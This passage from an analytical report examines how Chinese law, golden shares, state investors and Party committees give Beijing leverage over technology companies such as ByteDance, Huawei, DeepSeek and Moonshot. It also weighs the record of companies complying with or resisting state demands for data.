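The rules also have a defensive purpose. Security companies that see a report early can watch for attacks that use the flaw before a fix exists, and Cary and Del Rosso think the system probably improves China's defences for this reason. But they also found a drop in published flaws that fits poorly with a purely defensive purpose. CNCERT/CC's database used to publish a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the equipment that runs factories and power plants, but it published ten in 2022. If the ministry had been passing reports to the manufacturers, the flaws should have appeared in the database once the manufacturers had fixed them. One foreign company that complied with the rules told the researchers it received no reports in return about flaws others had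 found in its products.

The rules also bar people who look for vulnerabilities from sharing an undisclosed flaw with anyone overseas except the product's provider. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in a Huawei router can tell Huawei, but not a foreign telephone company that uses the router. The rules require an official assessment only when someone wants to publish a flaw before a fix is ready. ODNI describes a broader requirement in its summary, in which Chinese officials must complete an assessment before anyone can share a flaw overseas.

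Fears that the rules would cut foreign software companies off from Chinese research had not clearly come true by 2022. The Atlantic Council examined the credits that several large software companies give to people who report flaws, and found no significant effect on Chinese contributions except possibly at Microsoft. There, the steepest fall came in July 2020, a year before China issued the rules, and coincided with American sanctions on the security company Qihoo 360. Chinese regulators did, however, penalise Alibaba Cloud after one of its researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and first reported it to the volunteers who maintain the software. In December 2021 the regulators suspended a partnership with the company for failing to report the flaw to them.

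### Laws that restrict what a company can reveal

The State Secrets Law requires everyone, including companies, to guard state secrets. Article 13 lists matters that can be secret, including "activities for safeguarding state security and the investigation of criminal offences", as translated in LexisNexis' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). An order to hand over a customer's data could easily fall under that heading. Article 2 requires a legal procedure to identify a secret, so the order would not be secret automatically, but officials control that procedure.

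A company cannot disclose a secret order to its customers, its foreign subsidiaries' regulators or a journalist. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, revealing a secret connected with counter-espionage work can bring up to ten days' detention and a fine of 30,000 yuan, or prosecution if it is a crime. None of this expressly requires an executive to lie, and a company could decline to comment. But if a company that has always denied receiving orders suddenly declined to comment, it would reveal that it had received one, so it has a reason to keep denying them. For the same reason, a corporate transparency report that lists no secret Chinese requests is weak evidence that there were none.

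The 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law attracted attention mostly for its new rule on "work secrets", which are unclassified matters whose disclosure would have an adverse effect. NBC Chicago reported that Jeremy Daum called this the most problematic article because departments might apply the label too eagerly. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* says, however, that the category is old and applies primarily to government bodies. If so, the revision makes little difference to a technology company that receives an order, since the ordinary category of state secrets already covers the order.

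Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars anyone in China from providing data stored there "to any overseas judicial or law enforcement body" without approval from the Chinese authorities. If a court in Paris ordered a Chinese app company to produce access logs from its servers in Beijing, to establish whether staff gave users' data to Chinese officials, the company would need permission from the state whose conduct the court was examining. Handing over the logs without approval could bring a fine of up to 1 million yuan or, if the consequences were serious, a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $735,000) and the loss of its licence. The highest fine for refusing a Chinese agency's demand for data is 500,000 yuan. These financial penalties encourage a company to cooperate with the agency and discourage it from answering the court. However, officials must fine a company that refuses the agency,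 whereas they need not fine one that answers the court without approval unless the consequences are serious.

Article 36 does not mention private auditors, but nobody can be sure in advance what an auditor in China may see and take away. Since July 2023, espionage has included stealing, buying or illegally providing "other documents, data, materials, or items of concern to national security" for a foreign organisation. The word "illegally" gives an approved audit some protection. But Zhong Lun's *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, a guide by the law firm that wrote Huawei's 2018 opinion, describes how officials can decide afterwards that something was sensitive. In one case, the manager of an agricultural company colluded with a spy agency and sold it rice seeds under the guise of a joint seed-production venture. Secrecy officials then examined the seeds and classified them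 as intelligence, and in January 2024 a court in Hefei sentenced the manager to 18 months in prison.

The same guide describes a case closer to auditing. In late 2022, before the revised law took effect, state security officers in Suzhou took action against Capvision, a consulting company that paid Chinese experts to brief its clients. Officials alleged that the clients, some of them close to foreign governments and militaries, had obtained state secrets and intelligence through these briefings, and ordered Capvision to correct its practices. A technical audit is different work, but an auditor also asks insiders about things their employer does not publish and records the answers for a client abroad.

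A company could avoid some of these problems by keeping foreign users' data, and the records of who looks at it, outside China. Article 36 would then not apply to those records, and foreign auditors could inspect them without going to Beijing. The auditors could see whether anyone at headquarters had opened a file, but not whether an officer had told that person to do so, and the secrecy rules would stop the person from telling them. Outsiders testing AI models at a developer's offices in China would meet similar obstacles.

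### Limits on the agencies

Some Chinese laws restrict the state's use of data. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 governs what companies may collect and keep, and also limits state bodies' handling of personal information to their statutory duties. Article 38 of the Data Security Law has a similar rule for all data. State organs may collect data only "within the scope as needed for performance of their statutory duties", must follow legal procedures, and must keep what they learn confidential. A company could cite both laws if an officer demanded its entire customer database to investigate one person.

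Kokas concludes that the rules protect Chinese consumers from companies but not from the government. This slightly overstates what the texts say, because Article 38 limits agencies to their statutory duties. But that limit restrains a tax office, whose duties are narrow, much more than it restrains the Ministry of State Security. ODNI adds that the Personal Information Protection Law lets the government collect personal data for purposes it considers in the public interest.

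Outsiders would struggle to learn whether these limits have ever restrained a security agency. An agency that dropped a demand because a company's lawyers objected would have little reason to announce it. Chinese courts have published tens of millions of decisions since 2014, but the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Rule by Law* cites research indicating that they omit many cases that are probably sensitive. Finding no published ruling against an agency would therefore prove little. The commission, which advises the US Congress and is consistently critical of Beijing, thinks such rulings unlikely. It quotes Dan Harris, an American lawyer, on what Chinese lawyers call the 90-10 rule, by which courts decide fairly nine times out of ten but not when a case is critical to the Party's power.

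The vulnerability reports are a more direct test of a legal limit on the state, though under a different law. Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law provides that information government departments obtain through their cybersecurity work "shall be used solely for the needs of safeguarding cybersecurity". Companies' reports of software flaws appear to be such information, and using them to break into foreign networks would be hard to reconcile with the article. If the commission is right that the Ministry of State Security uses submitted flaws for espionage, officials either do not apply Article 32 to the ministry or interpret it so loosely that it permits hacking.

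## How much control do golden shares and Party committees give the state?

A state shareholder or Party committee can learn of a company's plans or change them from inside, without the legal demand that an officer relying on China's security laws has to make. The state holds a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which is in a different part of the group from TikTok, though TikTok's critics often cite the stake as proof of such control. ByteDance's Party committee is harder to reconcile with the company's assurances than the stake is.

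### What a 1% stake can buy

A golden share is a small state shareholding, often 1%, that carries special rights. According to Datenna (2024), a firm that sells data on Chinese companies, the holder can appoint a director, veto decisions and have a more direct say over content. In the best-known cases, the state bought a stake in a subsidiary that runs part of a group's Chinese business, not in the parent company.

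A state investment vehicle put money into a key unit of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, in April 2020, Yang and Goh (2021) reported for Reuters. The vehicle holds 1% of the unit and may appoint one of its three directors. It belongs to the China Internet Investment Fund, set up in 2016 by the finance ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator and censor. Weibo described the arrangement in a filing with the American securities regulator.

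In an exchange recorded on openparliament.ca, a Canadian member of parliament asked TikTok why the holder of a similar stake, 1% of ByteDance's subsidiary, would merit a seat on the board. An ordinary investor of that size would rarely get one. One director in three cannot win a vote alone, but would normally see the board's papers and can tell the other two what the regulator wants. The other two have good reason to listen, since the same regulator licenses online news services. Without a veto, then, a golden share lets the state learn of the company's plans early and try to influence them, but does not give it control.

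### The stake in ByteDance's Chinese subsidiary

The state bought its 1% stake in a company then called Beijing ByteDance Technology, which holds licences for the news app Toutiao and for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* cites a Reuters report that the parties agreed on the deal in late 2019, although the stake entered the company register only in April 2021. BNN Bloomberg (2021) named the buyer's three state owners as the China Internet Investment Fund, the Party-controlled national broadcaster and the investment arm of Beijing's city government.

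The buyer paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. That price values the whole unit at roughly $31 million, at a time when The Information called ByteDance the world's most valuable privately held technology company. The group may book its profits elsewhere, so the low price does not prove that ByteDance sold the shares for less than they were worth. Still, three state bodies can hardly have been seeking a financial return on $309,000.

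They gained the right to name one of the unit's three directors. The seat went to Wu Shugang, a Communist Party official who also worked at the Cyberspace Administration, according to Business Insider India. The China Project cites a Financial Times report that Wu has a say over business strategy.

In 2022 TikTok (2022) described the group's structure in a letter to nine US senators. The US government's lawyers, Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues, in *Brief for the Respondent*, described it again to the Supreme Court in December 2024. Put together, the two accounts show a chain that split below the parent:

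- ByteDance Ltd., the parent of the whole group, is a Cayman Islands company with its headquarters in Beijing. Global investment funds hold most of it.
- On one branch, ByteDance Ltd. owned TikTok Inc., the California company that provided the app to Americans, through a series of other companies.
- On the other branch is Beijing Douyin Information Service, the name that Beijing ByteDance Technology took in 2022. The state holds its 1% here.

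A parent company can give orders to its subsidiaries, but a 1% shareholder in one subsidiary has no legal power over the parent or its other subsidiaries.

### Testing ByteDance's reply

TikTok told the senators that the state's purchase was "necessary for the purpose of obtaining a news license in China" for apps such as Douyin and Toutiao. It added that the Chinese unit had no ownership of or control over any TikTok company, and that the Chinese government had no right to appoint directors anywhere in TikTok's chain of ownership.

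The American court papers support this. Prelogar and colleagues had strong reason to dispute TikTok's account, yet they traced its ownership to ByteDance Ltd. in the same way. They describe the group's ties to the Chinese state by citing the Party committee, the Beijing headquarters and Chinese law, and don't mention the 1% stake. The licensing explanation is also plausible. Paul Haswell, a Hong Kong lawyer whom Yang and Goh interviewed, saw the purchase as an attempt to rein in private companies that were gaining too much data and power, which is a domestic aim.

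TikTok's executives did not always keep to this defensible claim. In October 2021 its head of public policy, Michael Beckerman, testified that TikTok had "no affiliation" with the partly state-owned unit, according to a letter from the leaders of the U.S. Senate intelligence committee (2022). Two subsidiaries of one parent are affiliated in any ordinary sense. TikTok stood by Beckerman's testimony, even though it also wrote that ByteDance had developed the algorithms for both Douyin and TikTok and that the two apps used some of the same basic technology.

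Shou Zi Chew was more careful in 2023. When a lawmaker asked whether the Communist Party held a golden share in ByteDance that gave it control over a board seat, he said this was incorrect and that the Party had no voting rights in ByteDance. That was accurate if "ByteDance" meant the Cayman parent. A listener who did not know the group's structure would have concluded that no such seat existed anywhere in the group.

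The senators had asked whether TikTok would find out if the state's director viewed or shared users' data. In its 2022 letter, TikTok answered that the Chinese unit's employees faced restrictions on access to the American user database, but it did not address the director or confirm that the state had a seat on that unit's board.

Some suspicions about the stake go beyond the evidence. Sayari (2026), another seller of corporate data, suggests that ByteDance may have renamed the unit to obscure its ties to the state. TikTok said that several units changed their names for consistency, and dropping "ByteDance" from the name fits either explanation. Beijing does have power over TikTok's recommendation algorithm, but that power comes from an export ban, cited by Prelogar and colleagues, which it could impose without owning any shares.

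Sayari counts Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance as landmark cases of golden shares. At Alibaba, too, the Cyberspace Administration's stake is in a subsidiary. Sayari warns that such stakes are hard to detect with standard ownership checks, but journalists found the ones at ByteDance and Weibo in public records. The rights attached to these stakes are harder to discover, particularly when a company does not file reports with a foreign regulator.

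### State money in AI developers

By 2021, the China Internet Investment Fund had invested in two AI companies, SenseTime and CloudWalk. State investors took stakes in the developers of China's leading language models later, mostly as one group of shareholders among many.

DeepSeek took no outside money until its first funding round in June 2026. Under the reported terms, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion of the roughly 51 billion yuan, and the technology company Tencent put in about 10 billion. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, contributed about 980 million yuan ($140 million), or 2% of the round. In May, by contrast, Fortune (2026) had reported that a state semiconductor fund would lead the round, and described the investment as coming from the Chinese government.

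The state fund got unusual terms for that small investment. It was the only outside investor to invest directly and keep its voting rights, The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports. The others had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling. CIW's newsletter article *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026) calls this arrangement a new template for Chinese AI. It also refers to a "seat", but the reports it draws on mention votes but not a board seat.

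The votes carry almost no weight. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* gives a valuation of about 350 billion yuan for that summer, at which the fund's money would have bought roughly 0.3% of DeepSeek. CIW puts Liang's control at about 84%. Direct ownership may matter more for access to information than for voting, because Chinese company law lets shareholders of a limited company inspect records such as board resolutions and accounts. Investors in Liang's partnership are not shareholders of DeepSeek itself.

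State investors put far more into the second round, which raised about 105.5 billion yuan in the autumn. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) cites media reports that state capital supplied 27% of it. The investors included the state-owned telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom and the state-backed brokerage Citic Securities. *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that the partnership holding all the new investors' money owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, so the state's share is just under 5% of the company. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) explains that none of these investors can vote. Liang also controls this partnership.

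Outsiders had to piece much of this together because DeepSeek never announced its first round and, as a private company, has no routine duty to disclose its investors. One of the few public documents about the price is a stock exchange filing in which a luggage maker disclosed that it had invested in a fund that bought a small indirect stake in DeepSeek.

Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi chatbot, also has several state investors. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) lists China Mobile and funds linked to the governments of Beijing and Shanghai. The national AI fund was reportedly a main investor in a later $3.5 billion round (민, 2026, *‘키미 K3 흥행’ 중국 문샷AI, 투자금 5조원 끌어모았다*). Neither article mentions a board seat or a veto for the state. Moonshot has confidentially applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, and its prospectus, once published, should reveal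 more about its shareholders' rights.

The listing may also simplify Moonshot's structure. The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing* reports that the company will dismantle its variable-interest entity, an arrangement in which an offshore parent controls a Chinese company through contracts instead of shares. Beijing had made clear it was unlikely to grant an exemption. If investors end up owning the Chinese company directly, Moonshot could not use ByteDance's defense that the state holds no stake in its foreign parent.

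Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its founder, Tang Jie, and its chairman, Liu Debing, are the key controlling shareholders, according to Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026). Its backers include local government funds, and The Exchange Asia's *China’s AI Firm Zhipu Rises On Debut But Trails Hardware Peers* reports that these funds helped it win contracts with state-owned enterprises.

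Those contracts probably give the state more leverage over Zhipu than its shares do. Cheng quotes Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, as saying that state investors increasingly bring computing power and data as well as capital. A developer short of chips can outvote a small shareholder, but it can't easily replace a state telephone company's data centres. State investors do not protect a company from regulatory scrutiny, however. Chinese regulators have opened a data-security probe into both DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*.

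State shareholdings can't explain why foreign governments initially distrusted DeepSeek. When South Korean ministries blocked its chatbot in February 2025, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was still providing all of the company's funding.

### Party committees

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three full members, and Chinese company law requires firms to make that organisation's activities possible. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee discusses and decides major matters. In a private company, it has a more limited formal role, which includes promoting Party policy, guiding the company in obeying the law and leading the trade union. It owns no shares in the private company and has no formal vote on business decisions.

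A committee's influence depends largely on what jobs its members hold. ByteDance's committee has at least 138 employees, including the chief editor, according to the appeals court opinion that Prelogar and colleagues quote. Sayari names Zhang Fuping as both the committee's secretary and the company's editor-in-chief. A person in both positions would know what the Party wanted when deciding what an app should carry, without needing instructions from outside the company.

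ByteDance's reply about the golden share does not answer this concern. The American brief places the committee in ByteDance itself, whose engineers developed TikTok's recommendation system. TikTok also acknowledged that ByteDance plays a role in hiring TikTok's key personnel.

It is much less certain how often such committees change business decisions. The American lawyers, again quoting the appeals court, wrote that Beijing can "exert its will on the company" through the committee. They also conceded that the record did not show ByteDance manipulating content on TikTok in the United States at Beijing's demand. CNAS found that Chinese companies still make their own business decisions. CNAS and the court could both be right if committees leave routine business alone and step in mainly over politically sensitive content, but lists of members and job titles cannot show whether they do.

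### Influence without an order

Suppose the state's director at the Douyin unit remarks over lunch that the regulator would dislike a planned feature, and the managers drop it. The director has invoked no law and needed no official approval. The company has no fine to contest, no secret order to conceal, and nothing to list in its transparency report. The remark wouldn't appear in the board minutes either, though a formal vote would.

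This method is better suited to influencing business decisions than to obtaining users' data. Changing what an app promotes, or when an AI developer releases a model, only requires managers to make the kind of decision they make every week, and they could give a commercial reason for it. Obtaining one user's private messages still requires somebody to open a database, which can leave a record.

State investors have a financial motive for restraint. They put about 28 billion yuan into DeepSeek's second round and would lose money if a scandal drove away foreign customers. Their motive is weaker than a private investor's because, as Wang told Cheng, these investments are also meant to make China technologically self-sufficient.

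Most of the companies' assurances concern government requests. Even if TikTok has never received one and would refuse if it did, a director or a Party secretary could have influenced the company without making a request.

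## Can a Chinese company refuse the state, and what does the record show?

No public record exists of a Chinese technology company refusing a security agency's demand and going unpunished. Lawyers for Huawei argued in 2018 that the company could lawfully refuse to spy. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that legal limits do not bind the party-state. If Clarke is right, a foreign customer can learn more from what has happened to companies and their executives than from any statute.

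### Huawei's legal opinion

Two lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun wrote the opinion for the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator. The FCC was considering a rule to stop American operators from spending federal subsidies on suppliers that it judged a security threat. As Yang summarises the opinion, the lawyers made four main claims:

1. No Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor, meaning a hidden way into a network, so Huawei has no duty to install one.
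2. The laws on counter-espionage and counter-terrorism let agencies demand help only for clear and specific goals.
3. Chinese law contains safeguards for a company's legitimate interests, so agents cannot force it to act against them.
4. The National Intelligence Law does not cover Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China.

The claim about backdoors is the strongest, since none of these laws mentions them. But Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law lets officers request "necessary" support without defining "necessary", and an officer could say that a backdoor qualifies. Lester Ross, a partner at the American law firm WilmerHale in Beijing, told Yang that the argument was "disingenuous" because it left out the larger issue of how Huawei must cooperate with intelligence work. Zhong Lun answered that the law does not compel "malicious activities", which would breach the privacy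 that China's constitution protects. But the constitution's article on private correspondence makes an exception for state security and criminal investigations.

The opinion is less reassuring about data that Huawei stores in China. Wang Congwei, a partner at the Beijing Jingshi law firm, said that Huawei "cannot refuse", because several laws require companies to help with national security and investigations. He was a Chinese lawyer speaking on the record, so foreign hostility to Huawei doesn't explain his answer.

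Huawei told the British parliament in January 2019 that Clifford Chance, a London law firm, had reviewed Zhong Lun's opinion. Clifford Chance called the opinion a sound analysis but said that the firm was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. *Lawfare by proxy*, an article by the Czech research group Sinopsis, which had seen the confidential review, reports that the firm also warned readers not to treat the material as a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies. Huawei's publicity material in Poland nevertheless described the advice as "independent legal opinions". Clifford Chance is a respected firm, but given these caveats its review added very little independent authority to Zhong Lun's argument.

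Sinopsis also objected that Chen Jihong, who co-wrote the opinion, belongs to the Communist Party, but that does not make his reading of a statute wrong. Its better point is that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk disbarment and prison. A Beijing lawyer could safely explain the statutes but could hardly tell a foreign regulator that the state ignores them, and Huawei's customers most needed to know whether it does.

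Huawei also had support from outside China. Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who has served as an expert witness in dozens of cases involving Chinese law, submitted his own statement to the FCC. Clarke disagreed with it but acknowledged that it largely supported Huawei. DeLisle had much less to fear from contradicting Beijing than Zhong Lun's lawyers did, so an independent scholar could evidently read the statutes in Huawei's favour.

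### Clarke's reply

Clarke published an analysis of the Zhong Lun opinion in March 2019. He objected that, even on the lawyers' own terms, the opinion covered demands from the central government but left out those that provincial and local governments might make. His main objection was that the law does not constrain the state at all. The blog post *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call* (2019) quotes him calling China "a Leninist state that does not recognize any limits to government power" and saying that its means of pressure go well beyond criminal prosecution.

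Clarke's argument also undermines Zhong Lun's claim about foreign subsidiaries. He told Reynolds, in *US Legal Expert*, that a Chinese parent company must obey the authorities and that its wholly owned subsidiaries must obey the parent. He added that Chinese courts are an arm of the state and are not meant to check it. In Yang's article, Paul Haswell, the Hong Kong lawyer who also commented on the Weibo stake, called the territorial issue "a red herring". He thinks a company that refuses the state will face consequences, "be they legal or more sinister", whatever any law says.

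In November 2019 Huawei sent the FCC a commissioned rebuttal that called Clarke's interpretation misguided and unsupported by evidence. The rebuttal argued that Huawei could sue the government under China's Administrative Procedure Law if officials ordered it to install a backdoor. According to Reynolds, it cited a public court directory with millions of cases in which firms had challenged administrative acts. It also quoted Li Keqiang, then China's premier, as saying that the government did not and would not ask Chinese companies to spy on other countries.

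Those lawsuits are evidence that Chinese officials face some legal limits, since a company can sometimes win against a local tax or land office. But the rebuttal needed a case in which a company had resisted an intelligence agency, and the directory does not seem to have provided one. The law cited in the rebuttal also bars suits over acts of state in fields such as national defence and foreign affairs, and a cautious judge could easily extend that exception to intelligence work. A partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang, on condition of anonymity, that China had no such path for litigation.

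The Party's control over judges makes a company even less likely to win in court. NTIA (2020), the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications, told the FCC that Chinese law requires judges to support the Party's leadership and that the Party controls their appointment, promotion and dismissal. NTIA was arguing for restrictions on Huawei, but these features of the Chinese system are public, and China's leaders defend them. Li's statement is weak evidence, because a government that did plan to use Huawei for spying would have had the same reason to deny it.

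One of Huawei's experts conceded much of Clarke's point. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020) notes that the expert gave only a legal view, without taking political realities into account. Clarke and the expert could therefore both be right, since the expert described what the statutes permit and Clarke described what the party-state can do.

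### What follows if the law does not bind the state

If Clarke is right, repealing Article 7 would make foreign customers hardly any safer, because officials could still put pressure on the company and courts would still be unlikely to protect it. On this view, the state's power over companies does not come from Article 7, so citing it does not show much. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee said that the 2017 law only made explicit something that was already in effect (openparliament.ca).

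American officials have relied on two arguments, that Chinese law compels companies to cooperate and that the state can compel them whatever the law says. NTIA went through the intelligence and cybersecurity laws article by article, then added in a footnote that China's power to compel "exists outside any legal framework". If the footnote is correct, most of the statutory analysis was unnecessary. The FCC likewise concluded that Huawei would pose a significant risk even if the company's narrow reading of the law were correct.

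Sinopsis plausibly argues that governments cite the law anyway because, in a public document, officials can point to a published provision more easily than they can explain China's political system or release classified information about actual incidents. The Party also made the duty harder for Beijing to deny by writing it down. So Article 7 is useful evidence of what the state expects from companies, even if it is not the source of the state's power.

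But Clarke's argument can be taken too far. Sinopsis, which shares his scepticism, describes a system of "rule by law" in which the Party uses statutes to govern without intervening every day, and officials handle most matters through set procedures until the Party decides otherwise. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023) similarly describes the Party as treating law as a tool for using power, not as a limit on it. For that tool to work, thousands of officers and company lawyers need to know who may ask for what, and they mostly learn it from written rules.

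If a police officer in a provincial city asks an app company for a user's records in a fraud case, the company's lawyer probably checks the officer's paperwork and may send the officer away if it isn't in order. Repealing a duty to cooperate would matter here, because the lawyer could ask what authority the officer had for the request. It would matter much less if the Ministry of State Security wanted an exiled activist's contacts and senior officials cared about the result. Jeremy Daum reads Article 7 narrowly, but he also thought that a company could not meaningfully resist a direct request from the security services.

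Chinese law therefore protects foreign customers least in the cases that worry them most. Officials senior enough to set the rules aside are unlikely to be interested in a European retailer's sales records, but they might be interested in an activist's messages.

### Pressure that needs no statute

The FCC named several ways officials could press Huawei without invoking a law, including control over its subsidies, pressure through its labour union, and threats. Regulators can also delay a licence or open an unrelated investigation, and a company's managers would understand the connection even if nobody stated it. Some of these measures have a legal basis, but officials can use them for purposes not stated in the law.

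Executives also face personal risk. In the U.S.-China Perception Monitor's *Interview with Donald Clarke*, Clarke said that corporate executives in China disappear fairly often, in ways that do not seem justified even under China's own laws. His example was Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba. In October 2020 Ma publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Within days, the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. The sale would have been the largest in history at the time. Ma then dropped out of public view for about three months.

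The authorities never announced that they had detained Ma, and he had not refused a request for data. But he was a famous executive who annoyed the state, and his great wealth and good lawyers did not protect him. Another founder thinking of refusing the Ministry of State Security would have to take that into account. Ren Zhengfei's promise to say no was a promise to run this kind of risk, made before Ma's case showed how large it could be.

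Travel bans work in a similar way. Clarke described how a person whose company becomes involved in litigation in China may find that they cannot leave the country. Reports since 2025 suggest that the state has begun to restrict the movements of people who work on AI:

- The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that they might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain them.
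- The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had had to hand in their passports.
- The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that China had barred two founders of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving the country while officials reviewed its sale to the American company Meta.

These reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and the apparent aim of the travel restrictions was to keep technology and expertise in Chinese hands. None of the reports shows officials using a restriction to obtain users' data, but they still bear on whether a company could refuse such a demand. Yang found no public example of a company refusing Beijing's request for data except by leaving China entirely. Google closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 after pressure to censor results, but the FCC thought a company headquartered in China probably could not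 do the same. A founder who cannot leave the country has even less chance of doing so.

Officials may not need the cooperation of a company's leaders. The US House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that China's intelligence services need only recruit working-level technicians or managers. A chief executive could then sincerely promise to refuse every request and never learn that an employee had agreed to one.

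### Cases of compliance

In December 2020, American prosecutors charged Xinjiang Jin, a Zoom employee in China who handled the company's dealings with the Chinese police and intelligence services. They allege that he gave officials the names, email addresses and internet addresses of users, some of them outside China, and helped to shut down online meetings that people in the United States had organised in May and June 2020 to commemorate the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. According to the complaint, Jin's associates created fake accounts and false evidence that the hosts supported terrorism or shared child abuse images, and Jin used this to persuade Zoom to close the meetings.

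The evidence is stronger than in most such cases because prosecutors drew on electronic messages and Zoom ran its own investigation, fired Jin, and acknowledged that he had shared data on fewer than ten users outside China. The criminal charges remain allegations because Jin was in China, beyond the reach of American courts. But Zoom had no obvious reason to admit to data sharing that had not happened.

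Zoom says that China blocked its service in September 2019 and that, to get it restored, the company agreed to appoint a contact for police requests and to move the data of users in China to servers there. The state used access to its market to obtain an employee who would answer its requests, and that employee allegedly went further than Zoom knew.

The Zoom case shows that the risk arises when staff in China can access foreign users' data. It does not show that Chinese ownership creates the risk, because Zoom is an American company based in California. But a Chinese parent company usually has many more such staff than Zoom did, and its senior managers are also within the state's reach, so they are less free to dismiss the employee and tell the public.

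The allegation against ByteDance is more serious but has weaker support. Yintao Yu, a former head of engineering for the company in the United States, sued it in 2023 over his dismissal. In a sworn statement, he said members of ByteDance's Party committee had special access to the company's data. He alleged that in 2018 they had used it to identify and locate protesters and activists in Hong Kong who used TikTok. If this is true, the Party obtained data on users outside mainland China from inside the company, without needing to send ByteDance a demand.

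Yu's evidence was his own account. Lying in a sworn statement is a crime, so he took some risk by making it, but he was also seeking money from the company. ByteDance called the claims baseless. It said he had worked on a different app, Flipagram, and had not raised the matter in the five years since he left. No court has upheld the allegation. The statement gives readers who already suspected ByteDance some reason to be slightly more suspicious, but it is not enough by itself to support a case against the company.

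An older case is confirmed but did not involve foreign users. In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison after Yahoo, another American company, provided information about his emails. Outsiders could verify Yahoo's role because the court's verdict mentioned the information. Yang cites the case to show that China's legal safeguards for companies' interests have not stopped officials from demanding data that a company would rather not hand over.

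The FCC also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei technicians had helped African governments spy on their political opponents. This is a reason to doubt that Huawei's staff would always object to surveillance. But the requests came from the governments of the countries where the technicians worked, so the report is not evidence that Huawei obeyed an order from Beijing.

### Cases of resistance

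In the clearest reported case of resistance, Alibaba and Tencent refused to give their customers' loan data to Baihang, a credit-scoring company backed by China's central bank, according to a September 2019 Financial Times report. Affiliates of both companies were shareholders in Baihang. Both companies had an obvious commercial motive, since the data helped them decide whom to lend to and would have benefited their competitors.

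Two of China's largest companies apparently resisted a body backed by the central bank, and nobody is known to have gone to prison for it. This is evidence against the most absolute version of the critics' argument. The FCC, for example, quotes Jerome Cohen, a law professor at New York University, as saying that there is "no way Huawei can resist any order" from the state or the Party, in any context.

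Their resistance did not last, though. After the authorities halted Ant's share sale, they ordered the company to restructure. In September 2021 Ant's consumer lending service, Huabei, said it would send credit data to the central bank's database. The companies had delayed the state for about two years on a matter of financial regulation. The borrowers were in China, and no intelligence agency is known to have taken part, so the delay does not show that an executive could put off the Ministry of State Security, even briefly.

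Huawei's own history is harder to interpret. The Strategist quotes the company's 2018 position that it had never been asked to do intelligence work for any government. A reader's comment beneath Schneier (2025), *Huawei and Chinese Surveillance*, reproduces part of The Diplomat's interview with Eva Dou, a journalist who wrote a history of the company. The interviewer noted that, according to the book, Huawei had faced security demands from the Chinese government as early as the 1990s, and asked whether it had refused them. Dou replied that Ren had resisted becoming too intertwined with the state because he feared that bureaucracy would make Huawei less competitive. In the quoted passage she gives no example of a demand that Huawei refused, and she adds that technology companies everywhere must cooperate with their governments' security requirements.

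Huawei's statement and Dou's account can both be true if the demands in the 1990s concerned security inside China and Huawei did not count them as intelligence work. But a foreign customer who heard that Huawei had "never been asked" would probably not have guessed that the company had faced any security demands. Ren's wish to keep officials out of Huawei's business decisions is weak evidence of how he would respond to a single request for one customer's data.

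The lack of known refusals does not prove that companies always comply. When Yang asked Zhong Lun about it, a spokesperson said that such cases are rare in China, so the lack of a published precedent was normal. This answer suited the firm's client, but it is somewhat persuasive. Neither the agency nor the company would gain from publicising a demand that lawyers had persuaded an officer to drop, and the secrecy rules would also cover the refusal. American companies have fought their own government over data in open court, but a Chinese company has no comparable way to build a reputation for resisting.

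### How much does the missing evidence matter?

Governments have acknowledged some gaps in their public case. The House committee concluded in 2012 that China could use Huawei's equipment for spying, but did not find that it had. The American government made a similar concession in court about TikTok's content. The FCC said that public information was enough to justify its decision against Huawei, and that classified information, which it did not release, further supported the decision.

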